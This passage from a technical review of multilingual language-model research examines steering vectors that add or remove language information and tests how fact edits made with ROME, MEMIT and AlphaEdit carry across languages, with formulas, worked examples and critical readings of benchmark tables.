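| | Distance | 22.8 | 50.3 | 48.7 | 35.1 | 36.0 |
| | BiPO | 22.9 | 52.2 | 55.1 | 38.4 | 34.4 |

(XCOPA asks for the cause or effect of an event, XNLI whether one sentence follows from another, and M3Exam uses school exam questions.)

BiPO beats translation on four of the five tests with Aya but only two of the five with Llama 2. Training on outputs probably gives BiPO's vector something useful besides a shift towards English, such as information about how a good response begins. Otherwise, the distance method, which directly minimises the distance to English, should do at least as well as BiPO. It comes close or does better on MGSM and MMLU with Llama 2, but on XNLI with Aya it gains 0.6 points and BiPO gains 8.6.

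These vectors lower accuracy on English prompts. Llama 2 solves 32.0% of the English MGSM problems without steering, 31.6% with the Spanish vector and 24.8% with the Japanese one. Aya's accuracy falls from 43.2% to between 34.4% and 42.0%, depending on the vector. An operator therefore needs to detect the language of a request before adding the vector.

### Does it replace training?

Zhao and colleagues compared removal with two kinds of training on Qwen-2.5-3B. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate worked solutions, here from QwQ-32B, and reinforcement learning rewards it for correct answers. Both methods used translations of the 7,500 maths problems.

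| Method | Average on MGSM | English | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.78 | 86.0 | 35.2 | 12.4 |
| Removal | 59.02 | 87.2 | 40.8 | 15.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 49.09 | 80.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.33 | 82.0 | 53.2 | 14.4 |

The fine-tuning result is not usable. All eleven of its language scores are multiples of 10, which is extremely unlikely with 250 problems per language. The model appears to have answered only about ten questions in each. The paper attributes the low scores to poor translations and to small models having difficulty imitating large ones, but the drop may not be real.

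Reinforcement learning's lead over removal comes almost entirely from Bengali. Without Bengali, reinforcement learning averages 61.0 and removal 60.8. So for this small model, removal did about as well as a modest amount of reinforcement learning, with a tiny fraction of the compute. The researchers chose the model because it was the largest they could train on eight GPUs, so the result may not hold for larger models or longer training.

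Mahmoud and colleagues also compare steering with fine-tuning, but by their effects on hidden states. They found that fine-tuning Llama 2 to translate from English, like steering, made its internal representations of other languages more consistent with English. This suggests a similar mechanism, but it doesn't show that steering gives equally good answers.

### Adding the target language to worked examples

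*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* steers in the opposite direction, away from English. The prompt contains six worked examples with English questions, followed by a question in another language, such as Galician. The steering vector is the DiffMean between the Galician and English versions of such examples. In most of the better-performing settings, the vector is added at the tokens of the English examples, which moves them closer to the language of the question. The reasoning in the maths examples is always in English, whichever language the questions are in.

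For each language, the researchers searched 96 combinations of layer, strength and position on separate questions, and left the model unsteered if none of them helped. They also repeated the experiment with the wrong vectors. These are average MGSM scores over 12 languages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| English examples, no steering | 61.01 |
| Language's own vector, from general text | 62.00 |
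| Vector of the most distant language | 62.10 |
| Random vector | 62.43 |
| Own vector, same setting for all languages | 63.00 |
| Vector of the nearest language | 63.59 |
| Own vector | 65.87 |
| Examples translated by the model itself | 66.07 |
| Examples in the target language | 68.16 |

Steering with a language's own vector gains 4.9 points, compared with 2.6 for the nearest language's vector and 1.4 for a random vector of the same length. The random vector is a useful control, and it shows that direction matters. Each language has only 84 test questions, so the results for single languages are too noisy to rank vectors (the French vector works slightly better for German than the German vector does). Steering also performs nearly as well as having the model translate the examples, which uses an extra 324 tokens per question.

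Two other rows are less favourable. With one setting for all languages, the gain shrinks to 2.0 points, and Spanish falls from 77.4% to 70.2%. A vector computed from general translated sentences does no better than a random one. This suggests that the original vector also encodes something about the task or the prompt format, since ordinary sentences should work about as well as maths problems if it encoded only "Galician instead of English". However, vectors from a different maths data set recovered more than half of the gain.

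On XNLI, however, Llama's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 64.3% with its own vectors and to 63.4% with random ones, so the random vectors achieved about two thirds of the gain. The paper attributes this to searching many settings on the validation questions, which can partly adapt even a random direction to the task.

### Sparse features, and a simpler explanation

*Strengthening Target-Language Features* (Wang and Koehn, 2026) also adds information about the target language, using a sparse autoencoder. For each language, the method selects the three features that differ most from the average of the other languages, converts them into a vector and adds it to the last layer's output at the final prompt token. Gemma-3-12B then chooses between answers labelled A and B (or A, B and C on XNLI). Average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.8% on XCOPA, from 45.6% to 49.7% on XNLI and from 54.8% to 62.6%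 on PAWS-X, which tests whether two sentences mean the same. These are by far the largest gains from adding language information.

They may have nothing to do with understanding the language better. After the last layer, the model only rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by the output matrix. Write $w_A$ and $w_B$ for the rows of that matrix that score the two letters (including the fixed weights of the normalisation), and $s$ for the positive number by which the normalisation divides. Then

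$$\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B = \frac{(w_A - w_B)\cdot h + \alpha\,(w_A - w_B)\cdot v}{s}$$

The second term in the numerator is the same for every question in a language, so steering can only shift the model's preference between A and B by a fixed amount.

That can still raise accuracy a lot if the model favours one letter. Suppose the numerator is 3 for a question whose answer is A and 1 for a question whose answer is B. The model chooses A both times and gets one right. Subtracting 2 from both gives 1 and −1, which makes both answers correct. The model could already distinguish the two questions, and steering only moved the threshold.

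Gemma's unsteered scores fit this explanation because they are barely above the 50% that guessing would give on XCOPA and PAWS-X. Aya23-8B, an older and smaller model, scored 81.6% on XCOPA with a plain prompt in experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, though on a partly different set of languages. Counting how often Gemma chose each letter before and after steering would show whether the explanation is correct.

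Some odd results would also make more sense if each feature happens to favour A or B. Wang and Koehn dropped one of the three features at a time from each language's vector. Dropping the top feature raised accuracy by 10.5 points in Estonian and lowered it by 5.5 in Chinese. Averaged over nine languages, it lowered accuracy by only 0.25 points, which is strange if that feature strengthens the language. When Wang and Koehn rewrote the Chinese XNLI questions in Latin letters, the features they were strengthening became much less active, but the same vector raised accuracy by 14.75 points, compared with 9 in the original script.

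One of the paper's controls scales the hidden state instead of adding a vector. It has practically no effect, and couldn't have one at this position, because the normalisation undoes the scaling. On MGSM, where the model writes out a solution, average accuracy rose only from 80.5% to 81.1%. A change at the last layer and the last prompt token can directly affect only the first token of that solution.

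The argument doesn't cover steering at layer 6, which worked about as well on the validation questions. Dozens of layers follow layer 6, so steering there could have a more interesting effect. The argument does apply to Qwen2.5-7B's 3.3-point gain on XCOPA, which came from steering at that model's last layer.

### Why removing and adding can both help

Removing language information and adding it are less opposed than they sound. Zhao and colleagues do both, removing it in the middle layers and amplifying it in the higher ones. The example-steering experiments add it to English examples, which reduces the difference between the examples and the question. Removal and the vectors of Mahmoud and colleagues also reduce a difference, by moving the question towards English. On this view, the interventions help by making the parts of a problem more alike inside the model, and it matters less which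 part they move.

The controls only partly support this. A language's own vector works better than a related one, and a related one works better than a random one. Examples written in the target language work better still. But steering only the tokens of the question gave 63.9% on MGSM, nearly as much as steering only the examples (64.8%), even though the question is already in the target language and steering it should have moved it further from the examples.

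Switching to English reasoning could explain the gains from strong removal, and perhaps those that Mahmoud and colleagues found. It does not explain the example-steering results on MGSM well, because the examples contain English reasoning, which already encourages the model to reason in English before any steering.

Some of the gains don't seem to depend on language directions. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering along directions for memorisation and reasoning improved the understanding of idioms, especially in low-resource languages. In weaker languages, the model's top answers may simply be nearly tied on more questions, so many kinds of small change can change the answer. A search over settings then keeps the changes that produce the right one.

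The best evidence for a language-specific benefit therefore comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 3.4 points higher on MGSM with each language's own vectors than with random ones. Removing directions needs a similar test, which would remove random directions at the same strength and measure accuracy separately for answers that stay in the language of the question.

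## Editing a fact in one language and testing it in others

Replacing a single outdated fact calls for knowledge editing rather than steering. The best-known editors rewrite the matrix $W$ that an MLP uses as a key-value lookup. Their developers built and tested them in English, which leaves open whether an edit made in one language (the edit language) still works when someone asks about the fact in another (the test language).

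### One edit with ROME

The simplest of these editors is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find out where to edit, they ran the 48-layer GPT-2 XL on 1,000 facts it knew. They added noise to the tokens of the subject, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27% to 8.5%, and then restored one original hidden state at a time. Apart from states just before the answer, the ones that raised this probability most when restored were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, so ROME makes its edit there.

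Suppose someone wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle.

1. Write the fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is in the city of) and a new answer (Paris).
2. Take the key, $k_*$. Run several texts that end in "Space Needle" through the model, each with different random words in front, and average the inputs to $W$ at the last subject token. For GPT-2 XL, this happens at layer 18.
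3. Find the value, $v_*$. Use gradient descent to search for an MLP output at that token that makes "Paris" the likely answer. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that it remains a tower. The weights haven't changed yet.
4. Write the pair into the matrix:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $\hat W$ is the edited matrix, $Wk_*$ is the old value, and $v_* - Wk_*$ is the change to write. The columns of $K$ are 100,000 keys from ordinary text (Wikipedia), so $C = KK^\top$ measures how heavily such text uses each direction. The denominator is a scalar that scales the update so that $\hat Wk_*$ equals $v_*$ exactly. Among all matrices that satisfy this equation, ROME's $\hat W$ changes the values of the ordinary keys least.

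At any other key $k$, the edit writes only a fraction of the change:

$$\text{fraction} = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

For a two-dimensional example, let $W$ be the identity matrix, $k_* = (1, 1)$ and $v_* = (1, 6)$, so the edit must change the output for $k_*$ by $(0, 5)$. Ordinary text uses the second direction more heavily, with $C = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$. Then $C^{-1}k_* = (1, 0.25)$, the denominator is 1.25, and the edited matrix is $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\4&2\end{pmatrix}$.

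| Key | Value before | Value after | Fraction written | Fraction if $C$ were the identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | (1, 1) | (1, 6) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 4) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The last two keys overlap equally with the edited key, but the edit changes $(0, 1)$ much less because many other facts depend on that direction.

If $k$ is the key for the same fact in another language, this fraction is the overlap that Verma and colleagues measured. It doesn't translate directly into a success rate. Suppose Paris starts 3 points behind Seattle in the model's scores and the full edit adds 10 points to Paris. If the effect is proportional, 40% of the edit adds 4 points and puts Paris ahead by 1, while 20% adds 2 points and leaves it behind by 1.

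### What counts as a successful edit

Researchers ask four kinds of question after an edit, and a multilingual test asks all of them in the edit language and in every test language. For the Space Needle edit, English and Spanish versions could look like this:

| Test | English | Spanish | Desired answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The Space Needle is in the city of | La Space Needle está en la ciudad de | Paris |
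| Paraphrase | Where would a tourist find the Space Needle? | ¿Dónde se encuentra la Space Needle? | Paris |
| Locality | Pike Place Market is in the city of | El mercado de Pike Place está en la ciudad de | Seattle |
| Multi-step | Which country is the Space Needle in? | ¿En qué país está la Space Needle? | France |

With two languages, either of which can be the edit language, this gives 16 scores. The names of the metrics vary between papers. *Editing Across Languages* (Durrani, Mousi and Dalvi, 2025), a survey of multilingual editing, calls efficacy "reliability" and paraphrase "generality", and counts multi-step questions under "portability".

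The definitions vary too. In CounterFact, the set of 21,919 false facts that came with ROME, an edit counts as effective if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. On the older question set zsRE, Meng and colleagues required the new answer to be the model's most probable answer. CounterFact tests locality with questions about similar subjects that share the old answer, such as other places in Seattle, while zsRE uses random unrelated facts. The zsRE locality test is much easier to pass, and seven editing methods scored between 23% and 25% on it, about the same as the unedited GPT-2 XL.

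Efficacy alone isn't enough to judge an edit, as the CounterFact results on the same model show. Ordinary fine-tuning on one fact had an efficacy of 100%, but the share of correct answers about neighbouring subjects fell from 78% to 40%. ROME also reached 100%, with 96% on paraphrases and 75% on neighbours. An edit also works in only one direction, so making the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris doesn't change its answer to a request for a famous landmark in Seattle.

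### Many facts at once: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME writes one fact at a time, and repeating it thousands of times ruins the model. MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* by Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), writes a whole batch together. It stacks the new keys as the columns of a matrix $K_1$ and the changes they need as the columns of $R$, and computes

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad \hat W = W + \Delta$$

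$C_0$ plays the role of $C$, multiplied by a weight (typically 15,000) that sets how much the old associations count relative to the new ones. Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't require the edited keys to produce exactly the new values. In the two-dimensional example, with $C_0 = C$, it would make 56% of the intended change at the edited key.

MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. It first finds the hidden state at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then updates layer 3, aiming for a sixth of the required change. After running the model again, it updates layer 4, aiming for a fifth of what is still missing, and continues this way until layer 8, where it aims for all of the remainder. Updates to later layers can therefore make up part of what earlier updates missed.

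After 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 96.7% on efficacy and 89.7% on paraphrases, compared with 21.0% and 19.6% for ROME applied one fact at a time. MEMIT does less well when edits are made sequentially. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that it forgot just over a third as many earlier edits as ROME, but that neighbouring facts continued to deteriorate. MEMIT is still commonly used, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it to represent methods of its type.

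AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AlphaEdit*, confines the update to directions that stored knowledge hardly uses. It collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$ and applies SVD to $K_0K_0^\top$. It keeps only the directions whose eigenvalue is at most 0.01, as the columns of $\hat U$. The projection $P = \hat U\hat U^\top$ then removes everything outside them. With $K_p$ for the keys of earlier edits and $I$ for the identity matrix, the update is

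$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

For comparison, the paper writes MEMIT's update for sequential edits as

$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = RK_1^\top\,(K_pK_p^\top + K_1K_1^\top + K_0K_0^\top)^{-1}$$

MEMIT balances old knowledge against new, while AlphaEdit keeps $\Delta K_0$ at or near zero, so the values of the stored keys change little or not at all. Suppose that stored knowledge uses only the second direction in the example. Then $P = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$, and the key $(0, 1)$ keeps its value exactly. The edited key $(1, 1)$ receives only half of the intended change, because the term $I$ shrinks the update. If the edited key were three times as long, it would receive 90%.

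These are the results after 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, in percent:

| Method | Llama 3 8B, efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbours | GPT-J, efficacy | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 | 16.2 | 83.1 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 57.5 | 52.1 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 98.6 | 63.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 99.8 | 75.5 |

Since CounterFact only compares two answers, a model that chose between them at random would score 50% on every test. ROME and MEMIT have pushed Llama 3 much of the way there. AlphaEdit does far better, although the neighbours still lose 22 points on Llama 3. The guarantee covers the keys in the sample, and the neighbours' keys evidently differ from those. For the same reason, a sample of English text wouldn't protect Hindi questions whose keys use other directions. (LangEdit, a later method, adapts the projection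 to multilingual edits.)

### From translated test sets to CLM-Bench

Most multilingual benchmarks began as English ones. According to Durrani and colleagues, Bi-ZsRE (2023) used GPT to translate zsRE into Chinese, and native speakers checked the test questions. MzsRE (2024) used Google Translate to cover 12 languages, with no human check. Other benchmarks added multi-step questions in seven languages or extended coverage to 53. Translated benchmarks contain translation errors, and their subjects are mostly people and places that matter to English speakers. CKnowEdit (2024), an early exception, targets errors in Chinese language and culture, but it can't measure transfer between languages because it is only in Chinese.

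*CLM-Bench* (Hu, Zhou and Xiao, January 2026) starts with Chinese entries and adds English versions. DeepSeek-R1 generated about 1,100 entries in 24 subject areas, along with the English versions. Human reviewers removed duplicates and corrected errors, which left 1,010 pairs. Each has a question, a rephrasing of it, the true answer and a false answer to write into the model. In one example, the edit changes the main economic form of medieval Europe from the manorial economy to industrial manufacturing.

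That example isn't especially Chinese, and the researchers chose areas that both languages cover well. Chinese literature makes up 10.1% of the entries and modern Chinese history 0.8%, or about eight entries. CLM-Bench is therefore a more natural Chinese test than a translated benchmark, but it provides little evidence about editing facts known mainly to Chinese speakers. Its locality questions still come from zsRE, and it has no multi-step questions.

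### How far edits carry between Chinese and English

Hu and colleagues wrote 1,000 facts at once into four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, in Chinese, English or both. The table shows MEMIT's results, in percent, for three of the models. Reliability measures how closely the model's predicted tokens match those of the new answer.

| Model | Edit language | Reliability, Chinese | Reliability, English | Locality, Chinese | Locality, English |
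|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Chinese | 63.2 | 19.6 | 65.2 | 92.1 |
| | English | 44.4 | 75.5 | 88.7 | 90.4 |
| | Both | 63.2 | 72.7 | 63.4 | 88.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | Chinese | 67.6 | 22.4 | 48.3 | 71.8 |
| | English | 46.6 | 80.7 | 65.1 | 69.5 |
| | Both | 63.9 | 82.1 | 44.2 | 61.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Chinese | 7.0 | 27.4 | 12.2 | 85.6 |
| | English | 33.9 | 57.7 | 55.1 | 74.0 |
| | Both | 6.7 | 55.4 | 10.0 | 68.6 |

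Hardly any of MEMIT's edits to Llama3 probably transferred between English and Chinese. The model scores 44.4% in Chinese after English edits and 19.6% in English after Chinese edits. The paper doesn't report scores for the unedited models, but its results for PMET, an editor related to MEMIT, suggest a baseline. With PMET, Llama3 scores about 19.5 to 20% in English and 42 to 43% in Chinese, whichever language is edited. PMET seems to have changed almost nothing, so these are probably close to the unedited model's scores. The difference between MEMIT's two scores therefore may not support the survey's finding that edits made in English generally transfer better.

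The measure apparently gives credit for single tokens, because a test with only one edited fact produced scores of 80% in Chinese and 33% in English. That would explain how an unedited model can score 43% on false answers.

The benchmark's own transfer score isn't useful here because it can be high even when both reliabilities are low. Its values match the lower reliability divided by the higher, so for Chinese edits to Llama3 it is $19.55/63.21 = 31\%$. For Chinese edits to Qwen2 with AlphaEdit, it is 99% because both reliabilities are about 17%.

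The damage also stays mostly in the edit language. On Mistral, Chinese edits left Chinese locality at 12.2% and English locality at 85.6%, and Chinese reliability was lower after editing in Chinese than after editing in English. The fourth model, a Llama 2 with extra Chinese training, shows the same pattern. On Llama3, editing in both languages works nearly as well as editing in each alone, but on Mistral it also damages Chinese.

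AlphaEdit does surprisingly badly in this benchmark. After 1,000 Chinese edits to Llama3, all its reliability, paraphrase and locality scores are below 5%, and after 1,000 English edits its English locality is 12.5%. Fang and colleagues reported good results after 2,000 edits to a Llama 3 model of the same size. They wrote 100 facts at a time instead of 1,000, and the software or settings may also differ. Since the English edits fail too, these results aren't good evidence about transfer between languages.

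### Are Chinese and English edits independent?

Hu and colleagues also compared the weight changes themselves. They took MEMIT's updates at layer 12 of Llama3-8B for the same facts in Chinese and in English, and treated each matrix as one long vector. The cosine similarity was between 0.027 and 0.042, which makes the two updates nearly orthogonal. The update from editing in both languages was almost the sum of the two:

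$$\Delta_{\text{both}} \approx \Delta_{\text{Chinese}} + \Delta_{\text{English}}$$

The cosine similarity between the two sides was above 0.976, and the error was below 23% of the length of the left side. The paper concludes that the model stores knowledge in separate subspaces for the two languages, and that this explains why edits don't transfer.

The measurements are consistent with that, but they don't establish it. For two rank-one updates $r_1u_1^\top$ and $r_2u_2^\top$, the cosine similarity of the matrices is the product of two others:

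$$\cos(r_1u_1^\top,\, r_2u_2^\top) = \cos(r_1, r_2)\,\cos(u_1, u_2)$$

If the similarity is 0.4 between the value changes $r$ and 0.1 between the key directions $u$, their product is 0.04. Swapping the two numbers gives the same product but would mean something quite different for transfer. Two edits about unrelated English facts might be just as close to orthogonal, and the paper doesn't include that comparison. It also uses layer 12 because Chinese and English differ most there.

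The addition result follows largely from MEMIT's formula. If one batch contains both languages, $RK_1^\top$ is the sum of the Chinese and English parts. Only the inverse mixes them, and it does so very little when $C_0$ is large compared with $K_1K_1^\top$. Two English batches should then add up in the same way. The failed transfer in the reliability scores is better evidence of independence than the geometry.

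### Other types of editor

CLM-Bench covers only methods that find a place in the network and write a calculated change there. Durrani and colleagues describe three alternatives.

Hypernetworks are small auxiliary networks that learn to produce the weight change for an edit. MEND, the best-known one, turns the training gradient for a new fact into a weight update, which is fast once the hypernetwork is trained. LiME gives the hypernetwork the language of the edit as an extra input. There is little large-scale multilingual evidence for this type of editor.

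Retrieval methods correct a model's answers without changing its weights. They store corrections in an external memory and fetch the relevant one for each question, or put the new fact in the prompt. ReMaKE, a multilingual version, preserves unrelated facts very well, but its reliability often falls below 50%. It depends on matching a question in one language, such as Hindi, to a fact that may be stored in another, such as English. Facts in the prompt also take up space in the context window, especially in languages that need many tokens per word.

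Fine-tuning on the new facts, with or without LoRA, usually gets the edit right but does the most damage to unrelated knowledge. X-KDE instead fine-tunes the model on parallel examples to apply a stated correction when the question is in another language, so the model learns how to use edits in general. The survey rates X-KDE as the best overall compromise between reliability, handling of paraphrases and locality across languages, though this ranking combines results from papers with different tests. X-KDE also requires a large set of carefully prepared training examples, whereas a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds.

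## Why an edit in one language often fails in another

AlphaEdit did badly in CLM-Bench even in English, but Verma and colleagues got its English edits to work. They edited facts in English in two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, and tested the edits in English, German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. The table shows the CounterFact results for Llama, with efficacy in percent. The shift is the average change in the log-odds of the new answer against the old, so a shift of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7.

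| Method | Measure | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Efficacy | 96.99 | 89.61 | 58.74 | 54.08 | 57.86 |
| | Shift | 7.86 | 4.63 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| ROME | Efficacy | 50.78 | 72.62 | 49.61 | 46.70 | 33.59 |
| | Shift | 0.24 | 0.38 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.20 |
| MEMIT | Efficacy | 5.15 | 13.02 | 7.09 | 8.65 | 0.87 |
| | Shift | −6.80 | −2.03 | −0.57 | −0.63 | −1.61 |

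The shifts in log-odds suggest that hardly any of AlphaEdit's English edits reach Hindi, Urdu or Chinese, although its efficacy in these languages is above 50%. An English edit multiplies the odds of the new answer by about 2,600 in English but only 1.3 in Hindi. The paper gives no scores for the unedited model, but AlphaEdit runs at later layers changed the log-odds in these three languages by less than 0.04 and still had an efficacy of 45 to 65%. Llama probably knows fewer of the facts in Hindi, and so prefers the new, false answer about half the time even without an edit.

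The other two editors are weak baselines. MEMIT made the new answers less likely even in English. ROME's English edits worked better in German than in English, which suggests a problem with the set-up, since ROME had an efficacy of 100% on GPT-2 XL. This matters because most of the paper's analysis uses ROME at the same layer, layer 20. (On Gemma, ROME at layer 20 behaves more normally, with 84.66% in English, 73.69% in German and 55 to 60% in the other three.)

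### Two ways for an edit to miss

Suppose an English edit moves the Space Needle to Paris by writing the change $r_1$ at the English key. A Hindi edit of the same fact would write some other change, $r_2$, at the Hindi key. When someone asks in Hindi after the English edit, the matrix delivers $\alpha r_1$, where $\alpha$ is the overlap between the two keys, as in ROME's formula. The gap between what the Hindi question needs and what it gets is

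$$g = r_2 - \alpha r_1$$

To separate the two causes of this gap, split $r_2$ into a part along $r_1$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$r_2 = \gamma r_1 + r_2^\perp, \qquad \gamma = \frac{r_2 \cdot r_1}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2}$$

Then $g = (\gamma - \alpha)\,r_1 + r_2^\perp$. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up:

$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2} = (\gamma-\alpha)^2 + \frac{\lVert r_2^\perp\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2}$$

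The first term depends on how much of the English change carries over to the other language, and is zero when that share is exactly right. The second depends on the direction of the change, and no value of $\alpha$ can reduce it.

For example, let $r_1 = (0, 5)$ and $r_2 = (4, 2)$. Then $\gamma = 10/25 = 0.4$ and $r_2^\perp = (4, 0)$. If $\alpha = 0.2$, the edit delivers $(0, 1)$ and the gap is $(4, 1)$, so the sum is $(0.2 - 0.4)^2 + 16/25 = 0.68$. Doubling $\alpha$ to 0.4 lowers the sum to its minimum, 0.64. If the overlap is perfect ($\alpha = 1$), the edit delivers the full $(0, 5)$, which is too much, and the sum rises to 1.

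In Llama at layer 20, the averages for German are $\alpha = 0.212$, $\gamma = 0.470$ and $\lVert r_2^\perp\rVert/\lVert r_1\rVert = 0.913$. Putting these into the formula gives

$$(0.470 - 0.212)^2 + 0.913^2 \approx 0.07 + 0.83 = 0.90$$

With no edit ($\alpha = 0$), the sum would be 1.05, and with the ideal $\alpha$ it would be 0.83. For Hindi, the English edit lowers the sum only from 0.865 to 0.854. This calculation is illustrative because it squares averages, and the square of an average is not the average of the squares. But the direction term is so much larger that the conclusion doesn't depend on this. Verma and colleagues find the same pattern in both models and call the direction mismatch the main bottleneck.

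When many facts are edited in one batch, a Hindi key can also pick up changes meant for other facts. The paper measures this for MEMIT by dividing a key's total overlap with other facts' keys by its total overlap with its own fact's keys (each total is the square root of a sum of squares). In a batch of 50, this ratio would be 7 if all 50 edits affected a question equally. It is 4 to 5 for German but 8 to 20 for Hindi and Urdu, so a typical unrelated edit in the batch affects a Hindi or Urdu question more than the question's own edit does.

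### A better layer, or a correction afterwards

The mismatch could be due to layer 20 being a bad place to edit. To test this, Verma and colleagues took 82 facts and chose the best of seven layers separately for each fact and language. This lowered the average mismatch from 0.86–0.93 to 0.77–0.80. An operator couldn't do as well in practice, because choosing the layer this way requires knowing $r_2$, and therefore making the edit in the other language too. For Hindi, the best layer ranged from 4 to 24, and no layer was best for more than 27 of the 82 facts.

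Another idea is to learn a rule that converts the English change into the corresponding change in another language. The paper fitted a linear regression, a small neural network and a nearest-neighbour method on some facts and tested them on others. At layer 20, the best of them explained 3.6% of the variance in the German changes, 2.8% in the Chinese, 1.2% in the Hindi and 0.8% in the Urdu. At layer 28, the highest value was 8.4%, for German.

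This matters because a correction $f$ that uses only the English change can't beat the best possible prediction of $r_2$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert r_2 - \alpha f(r_1)\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \eta\,\mathrm{Var}(r_2)$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of the variance that $r_1$ and $\alpha$ together leave unexplained. If $\eta$ is 0.96, even the best possible correction based only on $r_1$ and $\alpha$ leaves 96% of the variance. The limit doesn't apply to methods that also use the Hindi key, the prompt or the name of the language.

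The estimate of $\eta$ is less solid than the inequality. All three methods first compressed the changes from 4,096 dimensions to at most 100. Anything outside those dimensions counts as unexplained, even if it is predictable. The paper describes how to calculate the best possible score after this compression but doesn't report it, so the true $\eta$ could be well below 0.96.

### Making the keys more alike

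If the keys are part of the problem, training could bring them closer together. Verma and colleagues fine-tuned layers 16 to 25 on up to 2,000 zsRE facts in parallel translation. The training made the MLP activations at the subject's last token similar when two prompts stated the same fact in different languages, and dissimilar when the facts were different. Ordinary next-word training on Wikipedia was meant to protect the model's other abilities. These are the results for ROME on Llama, before and after alignment:

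| Test language | $\alpha$ | Direction mismatch | Sum of the two terms | Efficacy | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 → 0.858 | 0.913 → 0.861 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 72.62 → 61.17 | 0.38 → 1.18 |
| Hindi | 0.025 → 0.618 | 0.901 → 0.952 | 0.85 → 1.03 | 49.61 → 50.19 | −0.02 → 0.00 |
| Urdu | 0.015 → 0.517 | 0.882 → 0.941 | 0.81 → 0.97 | 46.70 → 59.22 | −0.03 → 0.06 |
| Chinese | 0.086 → 0.579 | 0.966 → 0.960 | 0.98 → 1.00 | 33.59 → 39.51 | −0.20 → −0.15 |

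Alignment greatly increases the share of the English change that reaches the other languages, but the sum barely falls for German and rises for the rest. In German, $\alpha$ (0.858) now exceeds $\gamma$ (0.486), so the sum is $(0.486 - 0.858)^2 + 0.861^2 \approx 0.88$.

The efficacy results are mixed, and hard to interpret because fine-tuning may also have changed which answers the model preferred before the edit. In German, the shift tripled while efficacy fell. English efficacy also rose, from 50.78% to 63.59%, so the gain in Urdu may come from ROME working better in general. For AlphaEdit, alignment lowered efficacy by about 6 points in each of Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. On Gemma, alignment lowered ROME's efficacy in 14 of 15 language-layer combinations.

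The shifts support the paper's main claim more clearly than the efficacy scores do. After alignment, English edits shifted English answers by 1.45. If the effect were proportional to $\alpha$, the shift would be 1.25 in German, 0.90 in Hindi, 0.75 in Urdu and 0.84 in Chinese. The measured shift in German is close to this prediction, but the other three are near zero. More than half of the English change reached the Hindi key but barely affected the Hindi answer, as one would expect if the change pointed in the wrong direction.

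Alignment also damaged the models. On XNLI, where guessing would give 33%, Llama's accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points in every language, from 50% to 45% in English and from 45% to 37% in Urdu. Llama remained usable only for the first two passes through the training data. Gemma's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose in Urdu from about 15 to nearly 300 by the fifth pass.

### Is the gap why edits fail?

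The decomposition is exact, but a large gap doesn't necessarily mean a wrong answer. The gap measures how far the English edit is from one particular Hindi edit, and other changes might produce the new answer equally well. The paper proves only an upper limit on the loss of performance, so a small gap guarantees a small loss, but the loss may also be small when the gap is large.

In practice, the relationship is weak. Verma and colleagues compared the size of the gap with how much better an edit works when it is made in the test language rather than in English. The rank correlation (Spearman) was 0.22 for German, 0.20 for Urdu, 0.12 for Hindi and 0.11 for Chinese. The gap appears to be related to failure, but it is nearly useless for predicting whether a given edit will carry over. After alignment, Chinese efficacy rose by about 6 points although the gap didn't shrink, and Urdu efficacy rose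 by more than 12 while the gap grew.

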